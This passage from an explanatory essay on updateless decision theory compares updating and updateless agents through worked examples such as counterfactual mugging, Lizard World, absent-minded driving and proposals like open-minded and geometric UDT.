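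| Forward-looking learner | Any that covers the range | Charges 10 in 1/36 of periods | 66.7 |
| Updateless | Any that covers the range | Charges 10 in 1/36 of periods | 66.7 |
| Frozen-belief | Uniform | Always charges 2 | 68 |
| Frozen-belief | Average line 39 − 3.05 × price | Always charges 10 | 20 |

Learning here makes long-run profit independent of the prior, but doesn't maximize it. A monopolist who learns earns 1.3 less per period than one whose frozen beliefs favour a price of 2, and 46.7 more than one whose frozen beliefs favour the other price. Freezing a monopolist's beliefs without knowing which price they favour would therefore raise expected profit only if the probability that they favour 2 were above 97%.

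The updateless monopolist cannot tell in advance that learning will lower its earnings. Under its uniform prior, always charging 2 earns an average of 60 per period. About 19% of the permitted lines favour the high price, and a very patient monopolist expects to find out whether one of them is true, which under the prior would raise the average to about 62. It therefore chooses to learn, expecting to gain about 2 per period, but it actually loses 1.3.

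The outcome is independent of the prior only when a single equilibrium attracts every path. When two outcomes are stable, the prior can affect where the agent ends up. For example, an updateless version of the seller who misunderstood the competitor, with prior odds of 8 to 1 in the wrong direction, has the same 15/16 chance as the original seller of ending at the worse output.

### Histories with little or no prior probability

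The second premise is about histories, so an agent can satisfy it while giving the truth zero probability. For example, an agent that thinks a fair coin's chance of heads is either 0.25 or 0.75 still gives every finite record of tosses a positive probability. The updating and updateless versions of this agent always place the same bets.

When sales have normally distributed noise, every exact sales record has probability zero, so the argument can use probability densities instead. The best policy can then differ from the updating agent's only on a set of records with total prior probability zero, and the monopolist's true sales almost never fall in that set.

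The premise fails if every hypothesis rules out something that then happens. Suppose an agent is certain that a coin is two-headed, and it lands tails. Bayes' rule then gives an updating agent no posterior. For an updateless agent, instructions for what to do after tails contribute nothing to expected utility, so they all rank equally and the agent might do anything. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) treats this as a technical advantage of judging plans in advance, since an agent that chooses on the spot would need beliefs about an impossible event. This advantage is little help to an agent that has to act after something it ruled out has happened. Esponda and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that the agent's hypotheses allow for everything that can occur.

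A tiny positive prior probability is enough for the argument when the agent chooses exactly the best policy, but an agent that only approximates it may need a larger one. Suppose the agent that considers only 0.25 and 0.75 as the chance of heads watches 100 tosses and then bets on the next for a prize of 1. A fair coin gives between 40 and 60 heads about 96% of the time, but the agent's prior gives these records a total probability of only about 0.07%. If the agent accepts any policy whose expected utility is within 0.001 of the best, it might bet against its own posterior after nearly every record that a fair coin produces. An updating agent with the same tolerance applies it after seeing the record, so the record's low prior probability no longer shrinks the expected loss from a bad bet.

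### Changing tastes

The third premise fails when the agent's preferences change. Suppose a person always gives later payoffs half the weight of immediate ones, and can pay 6 tomorrow to receive 10 the day after. Today the deal is worth (10 − 6)/2 = 2, so the best advance policy accepts it. Tomorrow the same deal will be worth 10/2 − 6 = −1, so an agent that decides then will refuse. The advance policy and the later decision differ even though no evidence has arrived. Robert Strotz studied such conflicts in 1955 and described a strategy of consistent planning, in which the person chooses the best plan among those they will later be willing to carry out. Discounting at a steady rate causes no such conflict, because each passing day multiplies the weights on all remaining payoffs by the same factor.

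Learning what to value need not violate this premise. In the comments on *In defense of open minded UDT*, Demski discusses an AI that does not know whether puppies or rainbows are valuable, and gives each possibility a probability of one half. If rainbows are valuable, filling the universe with them is worth 100 and puppies are worth nothing. If puppies are valuable, filling the universe with them is worth 90 and rainbows are worth nothing. The AI will observe which possibility is true before it acts. Under the prior, the expected value is 50 for always making rainbows, 45 for always making puppies, and 95 for making whichever turns out to be valuable. An updateless AI therefore chooses the third policy, which uses what it learns. Its utility function stays the same because it already covers both possibilities, and only its information changes.

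### Memory and a single prior

Two further assumptions are easy to miss. The first is that the agent remembers everything it has seen and done that matters for later choices. The monopolist, for instance, needs to remember only how often it has charged each price and its total sales at each.

A standard counterexample is the absent-minded driver, which *From Natural Language to Extensive-Form Game Representations* (2025) sets out with specific payoffs. A driver gets 0 for leaving the road at the first junction, 4 for leaving at the second and 1 for driving past both. The junctions look identical, and the driver cannot remember whether one has already gone by. A policy that continues with probability p at each junction is worth

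4 × p × (1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²

This is highest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3. The derivation by history fails because any instruction for the first junction also applies to the second.

Whether an updating driver keeps to the plan depends on what the driver takes as given. With p = 2/3, the driver reaches the second junction on two thirds of trips, so one can argue that a driver at a junction should be 60% sure that it is the first. If the driver then chooses a new p for both junctions, the best value is 1/3, which conflicts with the plan. But if the driver reconsiders only the present choice and assumes p = 2/3 at the other junction, leaving and continuing are each worth 1.6, so the driver has no reason to depart from the plan.

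Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein proved a general version of this second result in 1997, as *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) recounts. (CDT, or causal decision theory, here judges an action while holding the agent's other choices fixed.) The best advance policy always passes the test, but worse policies can pass this kind of test too. In an example without repeated junctions from *Solution Concepts in A-Loss Recall Games* (2016), the best plan is worth almost 2.5, but a plan worth 2 also takes a best action at every point, given suitable beliefs about what the player has forgotten.

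The other assumption is that the agent has one prior and maximises expected utility. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Updating Sets of Probabilities* (2014), by Grünwald and Joseph Halpern, studies agents that have a set of probability distributions and choose the option with the best worst case. Suppose such an agent has to guess whether a light is on after seeing a signal. It knows that the light is on two thirds of the time, but it knows nothing about how the signal relates to the light. Before the agent sees the signal, the best rule is to ignore it and always guess "on", which is right two thirds of the time whatever the relation.

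After seeing the signal, the agent can no longer rule out any probability for the light. To protect itself against the worst case, it tosses a coin and is right only half the time. It would do better to choose a policy in advance than to update, even though its action in one branch doesn't affect its payoff in another. The best such policy ignores the evidence, as would an agent whose beliefs never change.

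Grünwald and Halpern show that the conflict disappears if the set contains every distribution formed by taking the signal's probabilities from one member and, for each signal, the light's conditional probabilities from any member. Without such a condition, the equivalence argument does not cover agents that guard against a worst case. This matters for agents that doubt their own models, because in Lanzani's theory such agents also guard against a worst case.

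### Who decides which evidence counts

The first premise fails in cases such as blackmail. The instructions for h then change both parts of the sum, and the best policy may sacrifice something at h to gain more elsewhere. According to Arbital, updateless theories are designed for problems where payoffs may depend on how the agent would respond to any input. Updating theories suit the narrower class of problems where payoffs depend only on the agent's response to the input it actually received.

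In a 2024 online discussion, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who helped develop this family of decision theories, wrote that learning, for an updateless agent, means reacting to new information as its past self would want in that branch of possibility. He rejected the idea that such agents are afraid of information. An updateless agent never needs to stay ignorant, because knowing more does not stop it from following its plan.

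Martín Soto, the researcher whose essay had prompted the comment, agreed and admitted to caricaturing the agents in places for illustration. An updateless agent can make a future action depend on future information if its prior ranks that policy highest. But Soto added that the same prior determines when the action should *not* depend on the information, for example because other agents could exploit the dependence. No rule for drawing this line is independent of the agent's beliefs, and agents with different priors will draw it in different places.

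Both descriptions fit the equivalence argument. Under its premises, an agent with a good memory and a single prior never ranks ignoring the evidence above the best policy that uses it, because the agent could see the evidence and still act as if it had ignored it. The agent may overestimate how much it will learn, as the monopolist does, but its prior never gives it a reason to disregard an observation that would change an updating agent's choice. With cross-branch payoffs, the prior can give it such a reason, and the agent has to judge how good that reason is before seeing any evidence.

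## When a fixed evaluation prior is never corrected

In ordinary problems, an updateless agent learns as an updating agent does. With cross-branch payoffs, it also has to consider histories that its observations have ruled out, and it weights them by its original prior, so some errors in that prior are never corrected.

### Counterfactual mugging

The standard example comes from Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). Omega, an honest being that can predict the agent's choices, tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid after tails. The agent first hears of the game after the coin has landed tails, and it will never meet Omega again.

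An updating agent refuses, because paying now brings it nothing. But before the toss, a policy of paying was worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, and a policy of refusing was worth nothing. An agent that knew about the game in advance could have signed a contract to forfeit $1,000 if it refused, and would have expected to profit from signing. Nesov's agent has no chance to sign such a contract, but if it is updateless, it pays anyway.

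If the agent's prior chance of heads is p, then

value of paying = 10,000 × p − 100 × (1 − p) = 10,100 × p − 100

This is positive when p is above 1/101, or about 1%. Suppose the agent believes the coin is fair, but the true chance of heads is 0.001. The agent expects to gain 4,950 from its policy, which actually loses 89.9 on average.

People soon asked which probability belongs in this formula. In *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability*, a 2009 post by MBlume, Omega uses the colour of a marble instead of a coin flip. It asks the agent for 1,000 units of utility if the marble is blue, and gives 1,000 if the marble is red and the agent would have paid had it been blue. The agent has spent years investigating the colour, and its probability estimate has risen and fallen. Should it use its latest estimate, its first one, or one in between?

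### Which evidence counts

Take an agent that is choosing between two instructions for a history h, such as paying and refusing. Let e stand for a course of events whose payoff depends on that choice, P(e) for its prior probability, and Δ(e) for what the agent gains in it by paying instead of refusing. If the choice does not change how probable each course of events is, paying ranks higher when

Σ P(e) × Δ(e) > 0

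The sum includes courses of events that do not pass through h. Let x be the evidence that all the affected courses of events have in common. Each P(e) equals P(x) × P(e | x), and P(x) is the same in every term, so it drops out:

Σ P(e | x) × Δ(e) > 0

The agent therefore acts as if it had conditioned only on x. It uses evidence that the affected histories share just as it would in ordinary updating, but evidence that distinguishes them never influences its choice, however much arrives. In an ordinary problem, every affected history passes through h, so x is the agent's whole record. In Nesov's problem, x is only what the agent knew before the toss, so the agent ignores that the coin landed tails.

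Whether an updateless agent learns from a piece of evidence can depend on what Omega predicts. In an example from *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025), Omega picks a coin whose bias is equally likely to take any value and lets the agent watch some practice tosses. In the first version, the reward depends on what the agent would have done after seeing those same practice tosses and then being on the losing side. The winning and losing cases share the practice record, so the agent learns from it. The paper uses smaller stakes, but with a payment of 100 and a reward of 10,000, the agent refuses to pay after seeing 100 practice tosses all land tails, because its chance of heads is then 1/102.

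In the second version, Omega considers every practice record the agent might have seen, and pays the reward with a probability equal to the overall chance that the agent would pay. If a record r has prior probability P(r), deciding to pay after seeing it adds 0.5 × 10,000 × P(r) to the expected reward and costs at most 100 × P(r). The agent therefore pays regardless of what the practice tosses show, even after a thousand tails.

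The answer to MBlume's question depends on the same detail. Suppose the agent starts at even odds and runs a test that is right about the colour 90% of the time, and the result is blue. If Omega's prediction takes the agent's actual test result as given, the agent should use its updated 10% chance of red and refuse. But Omega might imagine a world in which the marble had been blue from the start, and predict the test result as well. Then the branches where the agent pays and those where it collects have equal prior weight whatever the result, so the agent should use 50%.

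The rule is incomplete when the choice also changes the probabilities of events. In the blackmail case, for example, a policy of refusing prevents the release of the virus. Demski and colleagues therefore state that an updateless agent acts in a history as an updating agent would if its choice there has a negligible effect both on expected utility in other histories and on the probability of each history.

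### A new coin every week, or the same one

Suppose Omega comes back every week. The agent gives equal prior weight to two hypotheses, one that Omega's coins have a 0.005 chance of heads and the other that they have a 0.5 chance. The true chance is 0.001, so both hypotheses are false.

In the first version, Omega tosses a new coin each week. After heads, it rewards the agent if the agent would have paid that week after tails, given the same results in earlier weeks. Those earlier results are the same whether this week's coin lands heads or tails, so the agent can use them. Each tail roughly halves the odds on the 0.5 hypothesis.

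In the second version, from *In defense of open minded UDT*, Omega tosses one coin at the start and uses that result every week forever. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have paid 10,000 for every week in which the agent would have paid 100 after tails. The agent's only relevant observation is that the coin landed tails, which is what separates the two branches.

| Weeks of tails so far | Chance of heads used, new coins | Value of paying, new coins | Chance of heads used, one coin | Value of paying, one coin |
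|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.3% | +2,450 | 25.3% | +2,450 |
| 3 | 6.1% | +513 | 25.3% | +2,450 |
| 6 | 1.3% | +30 | 25.3% | +2,450 |
| 7 | 0.9% | −9 | 25.3% | +2,450 |
| 20 | 0.5% | −50 | 25.3% | +2,450 |

With new coins, the agent pays seven times and stops. A head in those first weeks would keep it paying for longer, but the chance of one is below 1%. Its working estimate settles at 0.005, the best-fitting hypothesis. This is five times the true chance but low enough for the agent to decide correctly. So the partial correction that Berk's theorem describes can still occur in a problem with cross-branch payoffs.

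With one coin, the agent never stops paying. Its total payments grow in proportion to time, reaching $700 after seven weeks and $52,000 after ten years. An updating agent pays nothing in either version.

Demski's example uses a fair coin and assumes that each dollar is worth the same to the agent, except that later dollars are discounted to keep the totals finite. A policy of paying in some weeks but not others has a value between those of always paying and never paying, so if it is right to pay once, it is right to pay every time.

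Demski expects many readers to grow uneasy as the payments add up, and for those who do not, offers a second version in which Omega uses a binary digit of π instead of a coin. An agent that was unsure of the digit when its prior was fixed will keep paying for the sake of a world where the digit is different, even though such a world is logically impossible.

These examples do not persuade everyone. One reader commented on *In defense of open minded UDT* that they would pay every week in the coin version but lean towards never paying in the π version, since a different digit might conflict with other things they know. Another argued that the weekly visits are like a single mugging with a recurring payment, and so raise no new issue. Demski accepted that the repeated mugging mainly appeals to people who already share the intuition, and considers the next example more persuasive.

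### Lizard World

Standard analyses of counterfactual mugging assume that the agent's prior matches the probabilities in the story. A real agent would have a much broader prior, learn about its surroundings, and eventually conclude that it was facing Omega. We can predict that it will pay only if we assume that nothing else in its prior outweighs the expected gain of 4,950. *In defense of open minded UDT* shows that this is a large assumption.

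Suppose an agent on Earth started with a 50% probability of ending up in Lizard World. The lizards there value updating for its own sake, and they reward any agent whose policy is to behave like an updating agent everywhere else. If the reward is large enough, an updateless agent refuses every counterfactual mugging on Earth. It knows it is not in Lizard World, but it still weighs the reward there by the original 50% probability when it chooses how to act on Earth.

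The same structure could support any conduct. Let w be the prior weight of Lizard World and 1 − w the weight of Earth. Suppose the lizards pay r for each week in which the agent would do what they want on Earth, and that doing it costs the agent c a week on Earth. Obeying them is better by the prior when

w × r > (1 − w) × c

Nothing the agent sees on Earth appears in this inequality. If it holds at the start, it holds for ever.

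For example, suppose the lizards want agents on Earth to burn $100 a week, and would pay $20,000 for each week in which they do. With w = 1%, the left side is 200 and the right side is 99, so an updateless agent burns $100 every week. An updating agent weighs the reward by its current probability of being in Lizard World. If a week of ordinary experience is only ten times as probable on Earth as in Lizard World, that week lowers the probability to about 0.1%. The expected reward is then about $20, less than the expected cost of about $100, so the agent keeps its money.

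A smaller prior weight can be offset by a larger reward:

| Prior weight of Lizard World | Weekly reward needed to justify burning $100 | Weekly reward needed to justify refusing Omega's fair coins |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 4,950 |
| 1% | 9,900 | 490,050 |
| 1 in a million | About 100 million | About 4.95 billion |

An upper limit on utility would help, because no reward could be large enough to make up for a very improbable world's low weight. But many such worlds together could still have a large effect.

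Agents need broad priors to learn about unfamiliar surroundings, and broad priors include many strange worlds. Solomonoff's prior, which covers every computable theory, gives some weight to countless worlds like the lizards'. In the comments on *In defense of open minded UDT*, a reader objected that ordinary Bayesians have a similar problem. For example, an updating agent might avoid apples all its life because it expects God to reward it for this after death.

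Demski agreed, but thought updateless agents were much worse off. An updating agent's belief in the heavenly reward can change with the evidence, and a designer can correct its expectations through feedback. In the lizard case, neither evidence nor feedback changes the relevant weight. A preference for simple hypotheses might have kept the apple hypothesis improbable, but it does not clearly rule out worlds like the lizards'.

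Another reader pointed out that a broad prior would also contain worlds that punish whatever the lizards reward, so the two might cancel. Demski conceded overstating the problem, but did not expect everything to cancel. When the rewards are large, the two sides must match very closely for them to cancel. Suppose one world, with prior weight 0.1%, pays a million a week for burning $100 on Earth, and another, with weight 0.09%, pays a million a week for *not* burning it. The difference in expected reward is 100 a week, slightly more than the expected cost of 99.8.

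The same issue arose in the discussion of *Counterfactual Mugging*, where a commenter invented No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. If the agent's prior gives No-mega a probability of p and Omega the rest, refusing has an expected value of $10,000 × p and paying has an expected value of $4,950 × (1 − p). An updateless agent therefore pays only if p is below about 33%, even after meeting Omega. A respondent in *Does UDT really get counter-factually mugged?* accepts this consequence and says that an agent with a broad prior pays because muggers are likelier to exist than anti-muggers.

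### Beliefs held when the prior was frozen

A fixed prior reflects what the agent believed when it fixed that prior, so the timing matters. Soto (2024), in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, warns that an updateless agent may act very foolishly because its beliefs were wrong when it froze its prior, especially in complex situations that arise later. There is no obvious moment at which an agent knows enough, because more information is always available and it is hard to judge in advance which of it would be useful and which would be harmful to act on. People know a great deal today, but Soto thinks a prior fixed now could still leave out something important.

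Under the rule about shared evidence, freezing the prior makes a mistake permanent only when the relevant evidence also distinguishes the branches that the agent's choice connects.

Theorists of updateless decision-making disagree on how early the prior should be fixed. According to the 2025 post *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)*, the strictest view fixes it before the agent existed, in case others examined the agent's program when deciding whether to create it. The agent would then judge its policies in almost complete ignorance, which the post argues greatly magnifies any fault in the prior. Bayesians who update can hope that reasonable priors will eventually lead to agreement, but an updateless agent may never move away from its prior in the cases that matter.

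The post objects even more strongly to fixing beliefs about mathematics, which Dai's theory allows. An agent that once misjudged a mathematical question could follow a bad strategy forever, even after proving the right answer. Fixing the prior later, once the agent knows the basic facts about its universe, would prevent many such errors. But the agent would then lose any advantage that depends on how it would have chosen before learning those facts.

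### The defence from the agent's own prior

Someone who defends the updateless agent can accept every loss described so far, because by the agent's own prior, the money it gives up in one branch brings a larger expected gain in another. When the updateless agent pays, it follows a policy that an updating agent with the same prior would also choose before the toss, and would commit to by contract if it could.

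A loss that grows with time does not show that the prior is wrong either. Even if Omega's single coin was fair and the agent's prior was accurate, the agent loses $52,000 over ten years after tails. After heads, it would have received $5.2 million. Someone who looks only at the tails branch would think the agent was wasting money, just as someone who looks only at houses that never flooded would think their owners wasted money on insurance.

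In some problems, an agent that always pays does better than one that never pays, however the coin lands. Suppose Omega asks for $100 after either result, and gives the agent $10,000 if it would have paid after the opposite result. An agent that always pays ends up $9,900 ahead, while an updating agent refuses and gets nothing. An updateless agent pays after both results as long as its prior chance of heads is between 1/101 and 100/101, so even a very inaccurate prior does no harm here.

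The updateless agent also has no reason to modify itself. In 2024, Demski noted that nobody seemed to have proved this. Demski and colleagues have since proved it for agents that choose a whole policy at once. For any policy under which the agent would modify itself, some other policy produces the same outward behaviour without the modification. If payoffs depend only on behaviour, the two policies are worth the same, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

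A commenter on *In defense of open minded UDT* argued that the assumption about payoffs could fail if other agents' choices correlate differently with an agent's early decisions than with its late ones. For instance, a human programming a simple AI probably reasons more like other humans than like the superintelligence that the AI becomes a thousand years later. The theorem also requires the agent to compare all its policies in one enormous calculation, which Demski and colleagues consider unrealistic. The agent evaluates every policy using its prior, so a false prior gives it no more reason to change itself than a true one would.

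*In defense of open minded UDT* presents the defence through an imaginary critic, who says that an updateless agent departs from the best play in its own branch only when it has a good reason. The critic adds that an agent has to trust its prior because the prior is the most accurate description of reality it can give. By the agent's own calculation, no other beliefs it can fully write down would serve it better.

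Demski replies that an agent can trust beliefs without knowing in detail what they are. Alice may think Bob's beliefs are more accurate than hers because he has seen more, or that her own beliefs will be better next year. The critic correctly answers that a policy can already use such beliefs when they become available, by treating them as observations, but the prior still determines how far the policy relies on them. Demski's main answer is that "prior reason" is not the same as "good reason".

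This calculation shows how a wrong prior affects the defence. Let p be the probability the agent assigns to heads given the shared evidence, and let q be the true probability. The agent expects to gain 10,100 × p − 100 each week, but its policy earns 10,100 × q − 100 on average.

- If p and q are both above 1/101, the error does not affect the decision. With p = 0.5 and q = 0.02, the agent expects 4,950 and averages only 102, but paying is still right.
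- If p is above 1/101 and q is below it, the agent pays when it should refuse. With p = 0.5 and q = 0.001, the gain in the other branch is real but far too rare, and the policy loses 89.9 a week on average.
- If p is below 1/101 and q is above it, the agent refuses when it should pay. With p = 0.001 and q = 0.5, it misses an average gain of 4,950 a week, as an updating agent always does.

In the second case, the defence still explains why the agent pays, because the policy was the best one by its prior. But the defence is now wrong that larger gains elsewhere make up for the losses. The agent will not correct the mistake if the evidence against its prior is also what separates the branches. With a new coin each week, the record of earlier coins showed that heads was rare. With a single coin, the agent would need other evidence about the coin, and Omega's prediction would have to treat that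 evidence as shared between the branches.

This calculation assumes a true chance of heads. Some Bayesians deny that there is one, because they think a probability describes only someone's uncertainty. On their view, once a coin has landed tails, there is no further fact about how likely heads was. Demski thinks we still need a standard for choosing which prior to give an updateless agent, and suggests calling a coin fair if it belongs naturally to a series with about half heads and no exploitable pattern. Lizard World does not belong to any such series, so its correct weight is much harder to specify.

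One can also read the prior as a statement of what the agent cares about. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai describes an agent with preferences about many possible worlds at once. If its preferences about each world are independent of what happens in the others, a probability distribution can represent how much it cares about each one. On this reading, an agent that gives Lizard World a weight of 1% cares about it to that extent. Evidence that the agent lives on Earth cannot show that this weight is wrong, and the agent willingly sacrifices what it burns there.

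Demski's *Geometric UDT* (2025) shows why the choice of reading matters. As in the earlier example, the AI's prior gives a probability of one half each to puppies being valuable and to rainbows being valuable, and the AI will soon observe which is true. This time, each possible set of values also counts what the AI would do in the other world. If puppies are what matters, they are worth 90 in both worlds, and if rainbows are what matters, they are worth 100 in both.

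| Policy | Value if puppies matter | Value if rainbows matter | Expected value by the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always make puppies | 180 | 0 | 90 |
| Always make rainbows | 0 | 200 | 100 |
| Make whichever turns out to matter | 90 | 100 | 95 |
| Make the other one | 90 | 100 | 95 |

An updateless AI always fills the universe with rainbows, even if it learns within three seconds of being switched on that humans value only puppies.

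A commenter argued that this is the right answer, since both sets of values count an outcome equally in whichever world it occurs, and rainbows take fewer resources to make. Demski agrees if the even split describes what people actually want. But if people want one particular thing and the split only reflects the designers' uncertainty about which, the AI has treated that uncertainty as a preference, and half the time it produces nothing people value.

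## Proposals for revising the evaluation prior

Researchers have proposed several ways for an updateless agent to correct its evaluation prior without losing everything it gains by planning ahead. LessWrong's *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, a topic page that Demski last edited in May 2026, describes the aim as allowing some changes in probabilities without fully updating on evidence. An agent that did this might stop paying for a reused coin, or ignore Lizard World, and still accept a single counterfactual mugging. But the old policy already ranks highest under the old prior, so no change of policy can be an improvement by that prior.

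### Discovering a new possibility

An agent may fix its policy and later think of a possibility that would have changed its choice. *Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin, 2023) distinguishes two ways to respond. A closed-minded updateless agent keeps to its plan. An open-minded one works out what prior it should have had if it had known of the new possibility at the start. It then follows the best policy under that prior, among those consistent with what it has already done.

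The open-minded agent builds a new prior over a larger set of hypotheses, without conditioning on its observations, and plans with that prior as any updateless agent would. Macé and colleagues worry that early AI systems will rush into commitments to get ahead of their rivals, before thinking of everything that matters.

They illustrate the idea with the game of Chicken, in which Alice and an opponent each either dare or swerve. The opponent moves first but can perfectly predict how Alice will respond. Alice gets 0 if she dares and the opponent swerves, −1 if she swerves and the opponent dares, and −10 if both dare and they crash. A normal opponent swerves if it predicts that Alice would respond to daring by daring, and otherwise it dares.

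An updating Alice who sees the opponent dare will swerve, because she would rather lose 1 than 10. A normal opponent therefore always dares against her. An updateless Alice who knows only of normal opponents plans to dare whatever the opponent does, and expects the opponent to swerve.

Suppose the opponent dares anyway. Alice's prior gave this no probability, and it makes her think of a "crazy" opponent, who dares whatever it predicts. Let p be the probability that she now thinks her original prior should have given to this type. Then

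value of planning to dare = −10 × p

value of planning to swerve if the opponent dares = −1

The second value doesn't depend on p, because a normal opponent predicts that she will swerve and so dares, just as a crazy one does. Swerving is better if p is above 1/10.

| Alice's plan if the opponent dares | Against a normal opponent | Against a crazy opponent | Expected value if p = 5% | Expected value if p = 50% |
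|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dare | 0 | −10 | −0.5 | −5 |
| Swerve | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

If p is 5%, the open-minded Alice still dares, even when she sees that her opponent has not swerved. A normal opponent would have predicted her choice and swerved, so she can tell that she is facing a crazy one and is about to crash. She has added a hypothesis to her prior, but she is still updateless and judges her plan by that prior instead of by what she has just seen.

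The proposal does not determine p. If Alice spreads probability evenly over two types of opponent, normal and crazy, she gives the crazy type 50%. But if she divides normal opponents into ten types, the crazy type gets only 1/11, and she dares. Macé and colleagues think it slightly more realistic for her to ask what processes, such as evolution, might have shaped her opponents and what strategies those processes tend to produce.

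Some philosophers and economists favour a rule called reverse Bayesianism, which keeps the relative odds of the old hypotheses the same when the agent adds a new one. This rule does not determine p either, since it does not directly constrain the new hypothesis. Anna Mahtani, Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson argue that it also fails in general, because a new idea can be relevant to how the old hypotheses compare. For example, suppose an agent thinks a coin's chance of heads is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.6, and then realises that the coin might come from a joke shop whose coins all favour heads. The agent should now consider 0.6 more likely than 0.4.

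### Exploiting an open mind

Suppose Alice would set p at 50%. A normal opponent can predict that if it dares, she will think of the crazy type and swerve. So it dares, and she gets −1, whereas a closed-minded Alice would have got 0. Macé and colleagues call an agent exploitable if an opponent does best by making it aware of something and the policy it then prefers earns less against that opponent than its old policy would have.

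They also define a more guarded open-minded agent, which revises its policy except where this would make it exploitable. In Chicken, this agent keeps daring. A normal opponent cannot exploit it, but by its own revised prior its policy is worth −5, while another available policy is worth −1. If p is above 1/10, no policy is both unexploitable and *ex ante* optimal, meaning best when judged from the start by the revised prior.

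Macé and colleagues prefer the exploitable agent, and the example supports them. If an updateless Alice had known about crazy opponents all along and had given them a probability of 50%, she would also plan to swerve, and normal opponents would dare against her too. She accepts losing 1 to normal opponents to avoid losing 10 to crazy ones, and she would do so whenever she learned of them. An opponent cannot exploit her with just any far-fetched idea. If she would give the crazy type less than 10%, she dares, and a normal opponent who tried to exploit her this way would crash.

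An open-minded agent may still want to make itself closed-minded. Macé and colleagues think this could happen if open-mindedness takes more computation, or if the agent fears acquiring beliefs or preferences it does not now endorse. It could also happen if others respond differently to the two kinds of agent. For instance, they may find a fixed policy easier to simulate, which would make it a more effective commitment. But a fixed policy can fail if the agent discovers a rule that makes one of its planned actions impossible.

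### Updating after a delay

The evaluation prior can also change in response to evidence about hypotheses the agent already has. In *In defense of open minded UDT*, Demski considers an agent that updates this prior, but late. Let P_0 be the original prior, and let P_n be what it would become if the agent updated it on everything observed up to time n. The condition that Demski calls Eventual Learning is:

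- At each time t, the agent acts as an updateless agent with the prior P_f(t), where f(t) never decreases and grows without limit.

If f(t) = t, the agent updates on everything immediately. If f(t) stayed at 0, the agent would be an ordinary updateless agent, which the condition rules out. Between these cases, the agent can delay each update. Suppose Omega makes its usual offer every week, asking for $100 after tails. The agent starts with even odds on heads and updates its evaluation prior on each observation a fixed number of weeks after seeing it.

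| Delay | One reused coin: total paid | A new fair coin each week | New fair coins, but payment falls due ten weeks after each toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | Refuses | Refuses |
| 1 week | $100 | Pays | Refuses |
| 52 weeks | $5,200 | Pays | Pays |
| For ever | $100 a week, without end | Pays | Pays |

With a delay of a year, the agent pays for the reused coin 52 times, then stops when its evaluation prior is updated on the tails result. With a new coin each time, it keeps paying because its evaluation prior has not yet been updated on the latest toss, though it can still learn from earlier tosses how often heads comes up. A longer delay lets the agent accept more kinds of deal, but also makes it pay for longer when a deal is bad.

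Demski's other condition, Learning-UDT, is stricter:

- For every n, there is a time t_n after which all the agent's decisions maximise expected utility according to P_n.

This has to hold for n = 0 as well, so the agent must eventually do what is best under both its original prior and every later version of that prior. The reused coin makes this impossible for an agent that starts with even odds, because paying every week is best under P_0 but refusing every week is best under the prior that includes the tails result. If the agent had been certain from the start that Omega would reward it for only the first 100 weeks, refusing would be best under both priors from week 101, and the agent could meet the condition by refusing from then on.

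An agent can therefore satisfy Eventual Learning by changing how it makes decisions, but it can satisfy Learning-UDT only if its prior limits how long one branch can depend on another. In Lizard World, for example, the lizards' rewards would eventually have to stop depending on what the agent does on Earth, or become too small to affect its choices.

Nobody has shown that a prior can meet this condition and still be rich enough to learn about unfamiliar surroundings, including ones with counterfactual muggings. Demski lists this as an open problem and mentions some progress by a researcher who writes as Diffractor.

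Such a prior could also be false, as it would be if an agent were certain that Omega will stop after 100 weeks and Omega never stops. Demski concedes that one coin could be reused endlessly in reality, but compares the restriction to a common assumption in learning theory, that no mistake is irreversible. Some mistakes are irreversible, but an agent that took every risk of an irreversible mistake seriously could not explore enough to learn. Demski also suspects that the restriction may come naturally to agents with limited computing power, since they can believe in only finitely many specific links between branches at a time.

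Demski uses Eventual Learning mainly to show how an updateless agent can fail to learn, and does not insist that rational agents satisfy it. One commenter would instead keep the prior fixed for physical facts and let the agent learn about logic. Such an agent could keep paying when Omega uses a coin, but should stop when Omega uses a digit of π that the agent has worked out.

### Bargaining among hypotheses

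Scott Garrabrant and Diffractor suggested treating an agent's hypotheses as parties to a negotiation. When an updateless agent adds up expected utilities, one hypothesis with a lot at stake can outweigh all the others. A bargain would limit what the agent may sacrifice under any one hypothesis.

Demski tries this out on the reused coin. Omega will come five times, and the agent has $500. The agent maximises the product of its final wealth in the two branches instead of its average wealth.

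| Number of payments | Wealth after heads | Wealth after tails | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | $20,500 | $300 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $40,500 | $100 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $50,500 | $0 | 0 |

This agent pays twice and then refuses, while one that maximised average wealth would pay all five times. But the calculation assumes that without an agreement the agent would have nothing in either branch, when in fact it would still have its $500 after tails. Measured from that baseline, every payment is a pure loss in the tails branch. Demski acknowledges this and imagines that the payments are part of some larger bargain.

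*Geometric UDT* turns the idea into a definite rule. The fallback is what an updating agent would do. For each hypothesis, the updateless agent calculates how much a policy would gain over this fallback if the hypothesis were true. It then chooses the policy with the largest product of gains, which economists call the Nash bargaining solution.

In the earlier example, an AI will learn whether humans value puppies or rainbows, and what it would do in the other world also counts under each set of values. Filling a world with puppies is worth 90 if puppies matter, and filling it with rainbows is worth 100 if rainbows matter. In a variant, each world is twice as good for producing what humans value in the other, so filling the rainbow world with puppies is worth 180 if puppies matter, and filling the puppy world with rainbows is worth 200 if rainbows matter. The table gives the value each AI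 achieves if puppies matter, then the value if rainbows matter.

| AI | Original example | Variant |
|---|---|---|
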